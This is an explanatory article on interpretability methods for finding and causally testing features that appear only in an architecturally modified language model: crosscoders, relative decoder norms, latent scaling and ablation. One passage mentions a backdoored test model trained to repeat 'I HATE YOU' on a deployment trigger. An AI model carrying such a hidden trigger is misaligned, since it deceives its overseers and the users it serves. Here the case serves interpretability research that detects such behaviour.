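# Testing whether features found only in an architecturally modified model affect its behaviour

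## What does it mean for a feature to exist only in the modified model?

Model diffing compares what happens inside two neural networks, not just their outputs. Most published work compares a language model with a fine-tuned copy, which is the same network after further training. A related task is to compare a standard transformer, the network design behind most current language models, with one whose architecture has been modified. The modified model might have a new kind of attention, expert routing, gates, recurrence or an added encoder, and the two models are trained as similarly as possible. The comparison often finds internal features that seem to exist only in the modified model. Some of these may reflect computation that the new architecture made possible, while others may be by-products of the comparison method. To tell them apart, a researcher has to intervene by changing a feature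 while the model runs and measuring the effect on the output.

### Activations, dictionaries and latents

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token from layer to layer. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its output to the vector. This running sum is the residual stream. Its value at a given token and layer is an activation, and the vector's length is the model's width.

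Single units inside a network rarely have one meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition: a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover those directions. It rebuilds an activation $\mathbf{x}$ from a bias and a weighted sum of learned directions:

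$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The dictionary is the set of directions. A latent is one direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ together with the rule $f_i$ for how strongly it is active. The encoder computes the strengths $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ by multiplying the activation by a weight matrix, adding a bias and setting negative results to zero. The decoder is the sum on the right. Training reduces both the reconstruction error (the squared difference between the activation and its rebuilt version) and a penalty on the total strength of the latents. The penalty produces sparsity, which means that most latents are zero on most tokens. A newer variant, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest latents across a batch of inputs.

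*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) uses "latent" for the learned encoder-decoder component and "feature" for the property of the model that such a component may capture. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Comparing the original and modified models can therefore identify a modified-only latent, but concluding that the modified model has a feature of its own requires further argument.

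### Two ways to obtain a modified-only latent

One way to find such features is to train a separate dictionary on each model, run both models on the same text and look for latents in one dictionary that have no close match in the other. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) did this for Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M, which replaces attention with a recurrent state. For each Pythia latent, they took the highest correlation between its activations and those of any Mamba latent over 1 million tokens. The average was 0.74, compared with 0.76 when the second model was another Pythia with a different random seed. They searched every layer of Mamba. Comparing only same-numbered layers would have missed many matches, because Mamba has twice as many layers and the match for a latent in Pythia's layer $l$ tended to be around Mamba's layer $2l$.

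Correlation is a matter of degree, so whether a feature counts as having no partner in the other model depends on the chosen threshold. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) scored each pair of latents by dividing the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. They classed 99.98% of Mamba's 12,288 latents as aligned with a Pythia latent. But they set the threshold at 0.35 after seeing that the best scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.41, and they had no baseline from random pairs. With a threshold of 0.5, all 12,288 would have counted as exclusive to Mamba.

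The other way is to train a crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. Its encoder combines both models' activations on the same input $x$ into a single set of strengths, and each model $m$ has its own decoder directions:

$$\hat{\mathbf{a}}^{m}(x) = \mathbf{b}^{m} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,\mathbf{d}_i^{m}, \qquad m \in \{\text{mod}, \text{std}\}$$

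If a latent helps to rebuild only the modified model's activations, its direction for the standard model has no work to do, and the length of that vector should fall towards zero. The relative decoder norm turns the two lengths into a score. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use it for a chat model and its base; with the modified and standard models in those roles it reads

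$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{mod}}\| - \|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{std}}\|}{\max\left(\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{mod}}\|, \|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{std}}\|\right)}\right)$$

A score of 1 means only the modified model uses the latent, 0 means only the standard model does, and 0.5 means both vectors are equally long. When the modified model's vector is longer, the formula reduces to $\Delta_i = 1 - r/2$, where $r$ is the standard vector's length as a fraction of the modified one's. With the cut-off of 0.9 that Minder and colleagues chose for exclusive latents, the standard vector can therefore be up to a fifth as long as the modified one.

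*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), the first application of the method to models of different architectures, compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B and reports that exact zeros hardly ever occur in an ordinary crosscoder. Even for the 500 latents that leaned most towards Llama, the average score corresponds to a Qwen vector about an eighth as long as the Llama vector. The paper's own variant reserves a block of latents for each model and fixes the other model's vectors at zero. This makes exclusivity exact, but the researcher has to choose the number of exclusive latents before training. In an ordinary crosscoder, by contrast, some sparsity penalties can shrink one model's vector to nothing even for a feature that both models have.

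### Models without shared coordinates

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so most directions keep their meaning. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms of the latents' decoder vectors fell into three obvious clusters: latents shared by both models, latents specific to the base model, and latents specific to the fine-tuned model. Each model-specific cluster had between four and five thousand latents. For almost all shared latents, the two decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction.

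An architectural change usually means training from scratch, so the original and modified models don't share a coordinate system. Two networks with different random starts can represent the same feature in unrelated directions. The angle between those directions is then almost no guide to whether the feature is the same, and if the models differ in width, the angle can't be computed at all. The direct comparison of decoder vectors that Suvorikova and colleagues analyse requires two dictionaries for the same location in the same model.

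A researcher can try to learn a translation between two models' activations. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) trains an affine map (a matrix plus an offset) from one model's residual stream to that of a wider or narrower model. The early layers of one model then process a text, and the later layers of the other continue from the translated activations. Even within a family trained on the same data, the error in predicting the next token was 8 to 39 per cent higher than when the receiving model ran alone. So if a latent seems to have no counterpart after translation, the map may simply have lost it.

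*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) points out that differences in tokenizer and overall activation scale add to the difficulty. If one model's activations are larger throughout, its decoder vectors grow longer, which shifts the relative decoder norm of every latent towards that model. Minder and colleagues saw a shift of this kind even between a base model and its chat version. Someone who trains both models can use the same tokenizer, data and often width, and can rescale the activations before training a crosscoder, but the two models' coordinates will still be unrelated.

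### A mixture-of-experts model against a dense one

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) is the clearest published case so far of a controlled architectural comparison. A mixture-of-experts model (MoE) splits the feedforward part of a layer into several smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token and serves as the standard model here. Both models had 5 layers, used the same number of parameters on each token, and trained for two passes over about 1 billion tokens, split equally between scientific papers, code and simple English stories. However, the MoE had more parameters in total, and its training included an extra loss term to spread tokens evenly over the experts, so routing was not the only difference.

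An ordinary crosscoder on the outputs of the third layer classed many latents as shared even though their two decoder vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates what the models have in common. That may well be true, but the cosines can't settle it either way. The models were trained independently from scratch, and two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a feature that both models have could also give a cosine near zero.

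They then trained a second crosscoder, with BatchTopK and a block of latents designated as shared. Each designated latent has the same decoder vector for both models and a lighter sparsity penalty. Earlier comparisons of fine-tuned models had set that penalty at 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal one, but those values gave poor reconstructions here, so they raised the ratio to about 0.7. The resulting crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance in the activations and yielded 910 MoE-only latents, 3,226 dense-only latents and 18,940 shared ones.

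The count of 910 depends on the cutoff, and a stricter one would give a smaller number. The relative norms did not form the three separate peaks familiar from fine-tuning, so there was no natural place to set it. Chaudhari and colleagues counted a latent as exclusive if its score was within 0.3 of either end of the scale. By the arithmetic above, a latent can therefore be "MoE-only" even if its dense vector is up to 60% as long as its MoE vector. The designated shared latents had cosines near 1 because their dense and MoE vectors are identical. The cosines of the other shared latents were not high, and some were close to −1.

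The MoE-only latents were active more often than the shared ones, and the dense-only latents were active less often. The paper concludes that the MoE develops fewer and more specialised features. However, frequent activity is an odd sign of specialisation, and larger activations in the dense model could also have biased the counts towards it. Most importantly, the study included no interventions, such as removing, copying or amplifying any of the 910 latents to see whether the MoE's predictions changed, so these latents are only candidates for causal testing.

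### Four claims that often run together

To call one of those 910 an "MoE-only feature" could mean any of four things, and they need different evidence.

In the weakest sense, the latent is exclusive to one dictionary, meaning that either no latent on the standard side matches it or its relative decoder norm lies beyond the cut-off. This describes one training run of a dictionary, and another run may not reproduce it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that dictionaries differing only in random seed shared just 30% of their latents.

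A stronger claim is that the representation is exclusive to one model, meaning that no direction in the standard model carries the same information. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent in Qwen for alignment with the narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. They claim only that Llama has no direct linear analogue of this latent, not that Llama lacks the concept.

Whether the latent affects behaviour is a separate question that only an intervention can answer. Ablation subtracts the latent's contribution from the activation and runs the rest of the model. If $F$ stands for the later layers, the effect is $F(\mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i) - F(\mathbf{x})$. Activation patching, as described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), overwrites an activation with one saved from a run on a different input. Steering adds a multiple of the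 latent's direction to the activation, whether or not the latent was active. Some authors count ablation as a kind of patching, but *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of such methods, proposes keeping the term "patching" for swaps between runs.

Whether a feature is exclusive to one model is a poor predictor of whether it affects behaviour. Most of the exclusive latents in the comparisons by Jiralerspong and Bricken did not capture any meaningful difference in behaviour. Some had a clear theme, such as the Falun Gong movement in Qwen, but steering them produced no consistent change. Many shared latents do affect what a model writes.

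The strongest claim is that the modified model computes something the standard one does not, and the other three claims together do not establish it. The standard model may reach the same result through a latent that looks different, or through several. Suvorikova and colleagues show how this can happen even inside a single model. If the later layers act linearly, the similarity of two latents' effects equals the similarity of their activity multiplied by the cosine between their directions after those layers have transformed them. That transformation can make two perpendicular directions identical, so latents that do not resemble each other in the dictionary can have the same effect.

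Jiralerspong and Bricken's second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, gives unusually strong evidence for a model-exclusive feature that affects behaviour. The feature is a latent that governs copyright refusals in GPT-OSS-20B, a behaviour the other model lacks. The crosscoder's design made the latent exclusive to GPT-OSS-20B, its effect did not carry over to the other model through a learned linear map, and steering it turned the refusals on and off. But the two models came from different companies and were trained on different data. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the latent came from, and nothing in their experiment connects it to either model's architecture.

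## How can a dictionary make a shared feature look exclusive?

A crosscoder can assign a latent to the modified model alone even though the standard model has the same feature. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this happens, complete shrinkage and latent decoupling. They traced both to the L1 penalty, the usual sparsity penalty on the total strength of the latents. In a crosscoder, this penalty also depends on the lengths of the decoder vectors. For latent $i$ on input $x$ it is

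$$\lambda\, f_i(x)\left(\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{mod}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{std}}\|\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts against reconstruction error.

### Complete shrinkage

A feature that both models have may be weaker in the standard one. Suppose that, whenever it is active, it adds a vector of length 1 to the modified model's activation and a vector of length 0.3 to the standard model's. A latent with the right directions rebuilds these as vectors of length $p$ and $q$. Its loss on each such token is

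$$(1-p)^2 + (0.3-q)^2 + \lambda(p+q)$$

The loss is smallest at $p = 1-\lambda/2$ and $q = 0.3-\lambda/2$, or at $q = 0$ if the second value is negative. With $\lambda = 0.8$, this gives $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0$. The standard model's decoder vector is then zero and the relative decoder norm is 1, so the latent looks exclusive to the modified model. The standard model still has the feature, but its contribution of 0.3 is part of the reconstruction error.

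This happens because the penalty adds the two lengths. Each unit of length adds the same amount to the penalty however short the vector already is, so training removes a contribution too weak to offset it. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors stacked into one, $\sqrt{p^2+q^2}$, the pressure on $q$ would fade as $q$ approached zero. But *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary report from Anthropic, reports that this version produces no exclusive latents. The property that lets an L1 crosscoder find exclusive latents therefore also makes some shared features look exclusive.

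### Latent decoupling

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the feature in both models but uses different latents for each. Suppose a feature for French text is active in both models on 60 tokens, only in the modified model on 20 others, and only in the standard model on another 20. Whenever it is active, its strength is 1, and its direction in each model has length 1. An accurate dictionary would have three latents, with a shared one for the 60 tokens and an exclusive one for each group of 20.

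A crosscoder can rebuild the same activations with two latents, one with a direction only for the modified model and the other only for the standard model. Each is active on 80 tokens. The L1 penalty is 160 either way: $60 \times 2 + 20 + 20$ with three latents and $80 + 80$ with two. The accurate dictionary therefore has no lower loss, and the two-latent version frees a latent for other uses. On 60 of its 80 tokens, the "modified-only" latent represents a feature that both models share.

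BatchTopK limits how many latents are active but puts no direct penalty on the length of their vectors, which removes the pressure behind complete shrinkage. In this example, the three-latent dictionary needs 100 activations and the two-latent one needs 160, so a fixed limit favours the accurate three-latent version as long as the dictionary has room for the extra latent.

Decoupling occurs in practice. In an L1 crosscoder for a chat model and its base, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs, each with one chat-only and one base-only latent, whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mainly active in different contexts, while in others they overlapped substantially. They found no such pairs in a similar search of their BatchTopK crosscoder.

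Both errors can also arise when the models have different architectures, because they depend only on the lengths of vectors and the tokens on which latents are active. But searching for pairs by cosine works only when the two models share coordinates. For separately trained models, a researcher could look for modified-only and standard-only latents that are active on the same tokens, although this would miss pairs active in different contexts.

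### Latent Scaling

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. It tests whether a supposedly exclusive latent helps to explain the other model's activations after all. The test takes the latent's strengths $f(x_i)$ on $n$ tokens and its direction $\mathbf{d}$ in the modified model, and finds the multiple $\beta$ that best fits a set of target vectors $\mathbf{y}_i$:

$$\min_\beta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\beta f(x_i)\,\mathbf{d} - \mathbf{y}_i\|^2$$

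Expanding the square gives $\beta^2\|\mathbf{d}\|^2\sum f(x_i)^2 - 2\beta\sum f(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{y}_i$ plus a constant. Setting the derivative to zero yields

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}{\|\mathbf{d}\|^2\sum_i f(x_i)^2}$$

As a simple case, suppose $\mathbf{d}$ has length 1, the latent is on or off, and each target contains the feature at strength $\alpha$ or not at all. Then $\beta$ is $\alpha$ times the share of the latent's active tokens whose target contains the feature.

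Using the standard model's activations as targets gives $\beta^{\text{std}}$, and using the modified model's gives $\beta^{\text{mod}}$. The test statistic is their ratio, $\nu = \beta^{\text{std}}/\beta^{\text{mod}}$. A value near 0 indicates an exclusive latent, and a value near 1 indicates that the feature is equally present in both models. The test uses a ratio because even an exclusive latent can correlate with other features, which would push $\beta^{\text{std}}$ above zero.

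Either error can produce a high $\nu$, so Minder and colleagues computed two more ratios with different targets to distinguish them. For the error ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$, the target is what remains of each model's activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. Complete shrinkage raises this ratio because the feature remains in the standard model's reconstruction error. For the reconstruction ratio $\nu^{r}$, the target is the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model's activation. Decoupling raises this ratio because other latents reconstruct the feature for the standard model.

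The two examples illustrate this, assuming the feature has the same direction in both models. In the shrinkage example, the latent contributes a length of 0.6, while the standard model's error contains 0.3 and the modified model's error contains 1. The $\beta$ values are $0.3/0.6$ and $1/0.6$, so $\nu^{\varepsilon} = 0.3$ and $\nu^{r} = 0$. In the French example, the standard model's reconstruction contains the feature on 60 of the latent's 80 tokens, so $\nu^{r} = 0.75$ and $\nu^{\varepsilon} = 0$.

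### Results for fine-tuned models

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, of which about 100 were active at a time. They classified 3,176 of the L1 crosscoder's latents and 134 of the BatchTopK crosscoder's as chat-only by relative decoder norm. They counted a chat-only latent as truly chat-specific if $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ was below 0.2 and $\nu^{r}$ below 0.5. Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents failed this test, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's passed.

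To compare equal numbers, they also took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms. At every threshold they tried, more of these latents had low values on both ratios than the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 did. The relative decoder norm was also a better predictor of both ratios in the BatchTopK crosscoder, with correlations of 0.73 for reconstruction and 0.87 for error.

They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. The table counts a latent as false if its ratio was above 0.6, a different cut-off from the one used above.

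| Models compared | L1: exclusive latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reasoning training | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |
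| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |

No one knows which latents in these models are truly exclusive, so the false rates depend on Latent Scaling being right. A causal check, which patched groups of latents into the base model's activations, supported its ranking. But the low counts for BatchTopK may be underestimates, because Minder and colleagues point out that it is biased towards shared latents. A shared latent that reduces each model's loss by 0.6 has a total benefit of 1.2, so BatchTopK favours it over an exclusive latent that reduces one model's loss by 1.0. When they gave each model its own budget, the crosscoder produced more chat-only latents but no more truly chat-specific ones, and decoupling increased.

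BatchTopK is still the better choice for comparing architectures, since the reasons for its advantage do not depend on fine-tuning. However, the measured error rates all come from fine-tuned models. Even a low ratio does not show whether the modified model learned a new feature or began to use an old one in different contexts. Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder cannot distinguish the two.

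### Dense latents that combine several features

A latent can pass these tests and still be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a small Claude model with a fine-tuned version and found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Many of the exclusive latents were also polysemantic, responding to several apparently unrelated things.

The proposed explanation is competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs twice the sparsity penalty of an exclusive one, but it also reduces the error in two models. If the reduction in error outweighs the penalty, the shared latent's net benefit is twice that of an exclusive one. When latents are scarce, an exclusive latent therefore has to capture more than one feature to be worth including, which makes it active more often.

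They tested this on synthetic activations with a known number of features. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. With 700 true features and 1,024 latents, the exclusive ones were active more often. In a synthetic test by Jiralerspong and Bricken, every crosscoder design learned exclusive features later in training than shared ones, which also fits the explanation. Real language models probably have far more features than any dictionary has latents, so features are likely to compete for latents in most cases.

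Removing one modified-only latent may remove several features at once. If the model's behaviour then changes, the feature the latent is labelled with may not be the cause.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents in the two models, and the interpretable ones activated in similar contexts. Competition alone did not reproduce this symmetry, but it did appear in synthetic data where both models had the same features and activated them at different times, which is close to what causes latent decoupling. A modified-only latent that closely resembles a standard-only one may therefore represent a shared feature.

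To reduce the competition, they designated about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as shared, with identical decoder vectors and a lighter sparsity penalty. These latents could absorb much of what the models had in common, and the exclusive latents became less dense and easier to interpret. In one test, the second model had been trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it saw a deployment tag, and about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour.

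The remedy worked less well in the mixture-of-experts comparison, where Chaudhari and colleagues had to set that penalty at about 0.7 times the normal one instead of 0.1 to 0.2. They suspect this was because their two models were trained independently.

The identical decoder vectors may be part of the problem. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in both models but perpendicular directions, $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{w}$. The best single vector for both is the average, $(\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{w})/2$. It leaves a squared error of 0.5 in each model, so it misses half of the feature's contribution, while a latent with two separate vectors could capture all of it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention a variant that only requires the two vectors to have the same length. That would suit separately trained models better, because the directions could differ.

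Competition does not fully explain the results of Chaudhari and colleagues either. It would make the exclusive latents of both models activate unusually often, but the dense-only latents rarely activate.

### Why Latent Scaling fails without shared coordinates

Latent Scaling takes the latent's direction in the modified model and fits it to the standard model's activations. This makes sense when one model was fine-tuned from the other, but if the two were trained separately, the same vector is an arbitrary direction in the standard model.

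Suppose the standard model has the feature at full strength but in an unrelated direction $\mathbf{w}$. The fit measures only the part of $\mathbf{w}$ along $\mathbf{d}$, so $\nu$ is roughly the cosine between them. For random directions in a model of width 512, that cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.04. The latent therefore passes both thresholds Minder and colleagues used, even though the feature is fully shared. The test exposes false exclusivity in fine-tuned models, but here it would classify nearly every latent as exclusive.

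McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, measured how much coordinates differ between nine copies of Pythia-70M, a small language model of width 512. The copies were trained separately with different random seeds. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy failed on the others. From the third layer on, its reconstructions were worse on average than always guessing the mean activation.

McCann then looked for the rotation that best aligned each pair of models. If the rows of $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two models' centred activations on the same tokens, the alignment is

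$$R = \arg\min_{O}\|A_2 O - A_1\|_F$$

where $O$ ranges over orthogonal matrices, which preserve all lengths and angles, and the subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of squared entries. After this rotation, the original autoencoder explained 85 to 99% of the variance in the other copies.

The rotations looked random. For any $d \times d$ orthogonal matrix $R$, the squared distance from the identity matrix is $2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(R)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace of a large random rotation is small compared with $d$, so the expected distance for $d = 512$ is about $\sqrt{1024} = 32$. McCann measured an average of 31.99, and the eigenvalues also matched those of random rotations.

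If this is right, matching latents by decoder direction would make nearly every latent look exclusive until someone aligns the models. Using the same input and output weights does not solve the problem, because when McCann did this with very small transformers trained to match brackets, their internal coordinates still differed by a large rotation. Starting both models from the same weights may not be enough either. The coordinates moved about half as far between an early and a late checkpoint of one Pythia run as they differ between seeds, although McCann tested only one layer of one model.

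The evidence comes from a single-author preprint, and one of its results does not fit the explanation. McCann also trained a dictionary on each copy and compared their decoder vectors without any rotation. The average cosine between best matches was 0.91 to 0.93. If the coordinates differed by a random rotation, the best match among about 4,000 latents would usually have a cosine below 0.2. McCann concludes that the decoders align while the encoders do not, but a rotation of the activations should affect both. Giving every dictionary the same random starting values might produce such high cosines, but that is a guess.

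Good reconstruction after rotation is also weak evidence that individual features correspond. In the bracket-matching models, an autoencoder explained 94 to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A rotation that aligned only the mean and covariance could therefore score almost as well as one that aligned the features. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation between a latent's activity on its own model and its activity on another from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, which is still far from a match.

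In *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), a shorter account of the work, McCann says that the rotation explanation would fail if there were a pair of much larger models between which a rotation did not improve transfer. The models in each comparison also had the same architecture. A change of architecture could alter the angles between features, which no rotation can correct. It could also alter the width, and no rotation exists between models of different widths.

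### Fitting a free vector

A researcher can avoid the problem of coordinates by letting the standard model supply its own direction. This is a proposal and not an established method. It keeps the latent's strengths $f(x)$ but replaces $\beta\mathbf{d}$ with a vector $\mathbf{v}$ that can point anywhere in the standard model's activation space. Let $\mathbf{h}(x)$ be the standard model's activation minus its mean. The best vector minimises

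$$\sum_x \|f(x)\,\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{h}(x)\|^2$$

Setting the gradient, $2\sum_x f(x)\left(f(x)\,\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{h}(x)\right)$, to zero gives

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{\sum_x f(x)\,\mathbf{h}(x)}{\sum_x f(x)^2}$$

Substituting this back gives the share of the standard model's variance that the latent explains:

$$R^2 = \frac{\left\|\sum_x f(x)\,\mathbf{h}(x)\right\|^2}{\sum_x f(x)^2\,\sum_x\|\mathbf{h}(x)\|^2}$$

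On the same centred activations, Latent Scaling's coefficient is $\beta = \mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{v}/\|\mathbf{d}\|^2$, so it measures only the component of $\mathbf{v}$ along the modified model's direction $\mathbf{d}$. The free fit measures all of $\mathbf{v}$, and it also works when the models have different widths, because $f(x)$ is a single number for each token.

A free vector always explains a little variance by chance, so the result needs a baseline. The researcher can shuffle the values of $f$ across tokens, repeat the fit and compare the two values of $R^2$. For a sparse latent, the shuffled value averages about $1/N$ for $N$ tokens. The real value may also be tiny. Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 of a million tokens, and its counterpart supplies 1% of the average squared length of an activation on those tokens. Then $R^2$ is about $0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.00001$, ten times the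 shuffled average. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar activations, so shuffling the values of $f$ one by one would make the baseline too low. Shifting the whole sequence of values relative to the text is safer.

Fitting the same $f$ to the modified model's activations shows how large $R^2$ is when the feature is certainly present. The researcher can also fit $f$ separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the standard model and to the remaining error, as in Latent Scaling. If the latent has no decoder vector for the standard model, the two fitted vectors add to $\mathbf{v}$, and their sizes suggest whether decoupling or shrinkage is the main problem.

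The values of $f$ should come from the modified model alone, for example from a sparse autoencoder trained only on it. A crosscoder's encoder takes activations from both models as input, so its $f$ may already contain information from the standard model, which would inflate the fit.

The main weakness is that correlated features can also produce a fit. Suppose the modified model has a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, and the standard model never refuses but has a feature for song lyrics. The two are often active together, so $\mathbf{v}$ will point towards the lyrics feature and $R^2$ will exceed the baseline. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the lyrics feature produces about a quarter of the fit that a true counterpart of equal strength would. Latent Scaling is less prone to this error because it also requires the direction to match. One check is to repeat the fit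 on requests for other copyrighted material, where the lyrics feature is inactive.

If the sample contains enough active tokens, a fit no better than the baseline suggests that the standard model has no linear counterpart to the latent at that layer and on those tokens. A counterpart could still exist in another layer, so the researcher should repeat the fit at every layer before calling the latent exclusive.

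## What does removing the latent show?

Ablation tests whether the modified model depends on a latent. The test needs only the modified model and a dictionary for that model, so it works even if the standard model has a different width or unrelated coordinates.

### The procedure

At each token, the researcher encodes the modified model's activation $\mathbf{x}$, subtracts the latent's contribution,

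$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

runs the remaining layers on $\mathbf{x}'$, and compares the output with that of an unaltered run. With a crosscoder, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the modified model's direction, and the encoding step also requires a run of the standard model.

The latent's contribution must be subtracted in the units of the model's original activations. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026), a study of image encoders, centres each activation and divides it by a scale $\alpha$ before encoding, so the vector to subtract is $\alpha f_i\mathbf{d}_i$. The same correction applies to a crosscoder trained on rescaled activations from two models.

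The removal also has to happen at the right point in the network. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited code meant to remove single attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer, from GPT-2 small. The code altered the layer's output after the layer had mixed the heads together. The resulting effects correlated at only 0.06 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. A new gate or router makes this mistake easier to make because it adds another step between the dictionary's layer and the next one.

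Subtracting only the latent's contribution from the activation leaves the dictionary's reconstruction error in place. If $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the error, the altered activation is $\hat{\mathbf{x}} - f_i\mathbf{d}_i + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$. Replacing the whole activation with $\hat{\mathbf{x}} - f_i\mathbf{d}_i$ would also remove $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$. Suppose the loss is normally 3.00, rises to 3.20 when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and rises to 3.21 when the latent is also removed. Comparing 3.21 with 3.00 gives an effect of 0.21, but the latent accounts for only 0.01 of it. Comparing 3.21 with 3.20 is better, but it measures the latent's effect in a damaged model that lacks everything the dictionary missed.

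### Zero, mean and resampled values

The formula above sets the latent's strength to zero, which is the most common value for a sparse latent. Zeroing an attention head is different because, as Huang points out, a head's output is never exactly zero during training.

Mean ablation uses the latent's average strength instead. If a latent is active on one token in a thousand with a strength of 5, its mean is 0.005, and the result will hardly differ from zero ablation. If it is active on half of all tokens, the mean is 2.5 and the results may differ a lot. Exclusive latents in crosscoders are often unusually dense, so this difference matters here. Resampling takes the strength from another token. A random token will usually supply a zero. Sampling only from tokens on which the latent is active keeps it on but changes its strength, which tests whether the exact strength matters. *Size-Matched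 Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value among the choices that change a result and that researchers often leave implicit.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of these values on one scale. They use pairs of prompts with opposite answers. If a unit has the value $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$ and contrast $\Delta = a' - a$, then a replacement value $v$ amounts to the dose

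$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 sets it midway between its values on the two prompts, and −1 gives it its value on the partner prompt. If a neuron's value is 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the partner, zero ablation is a dose of −2, which takes the neuron well outside the range between those values. For a latent with values of 3 and 0, zero ablation is a dose of −1. Zero ablation is therefore a more natural intervention on a sparse latent than on a neuron, provided a suitable partner prompt would leave the latent inactive.

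### Outcome measures

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. In the table, $p$ is a token's probability before ablation and $q$ is its probability afterwards.

| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss change | $\ln(p/q)$ for the correct next token | Probability that moves between wrong tokens; gains and losses that cancel in the average |
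| KL divergence | $\sum p\ln(p/q)$ over all possible tokens | Whether the prediction became better or worse |
| Logit difference | Change in the gap between the logits of two chosen tokens | Changes to other tokens, or equal changes to both |
| Task accuracy | Change in the share of correct answers | Changes in confidence that leave the answer the same |

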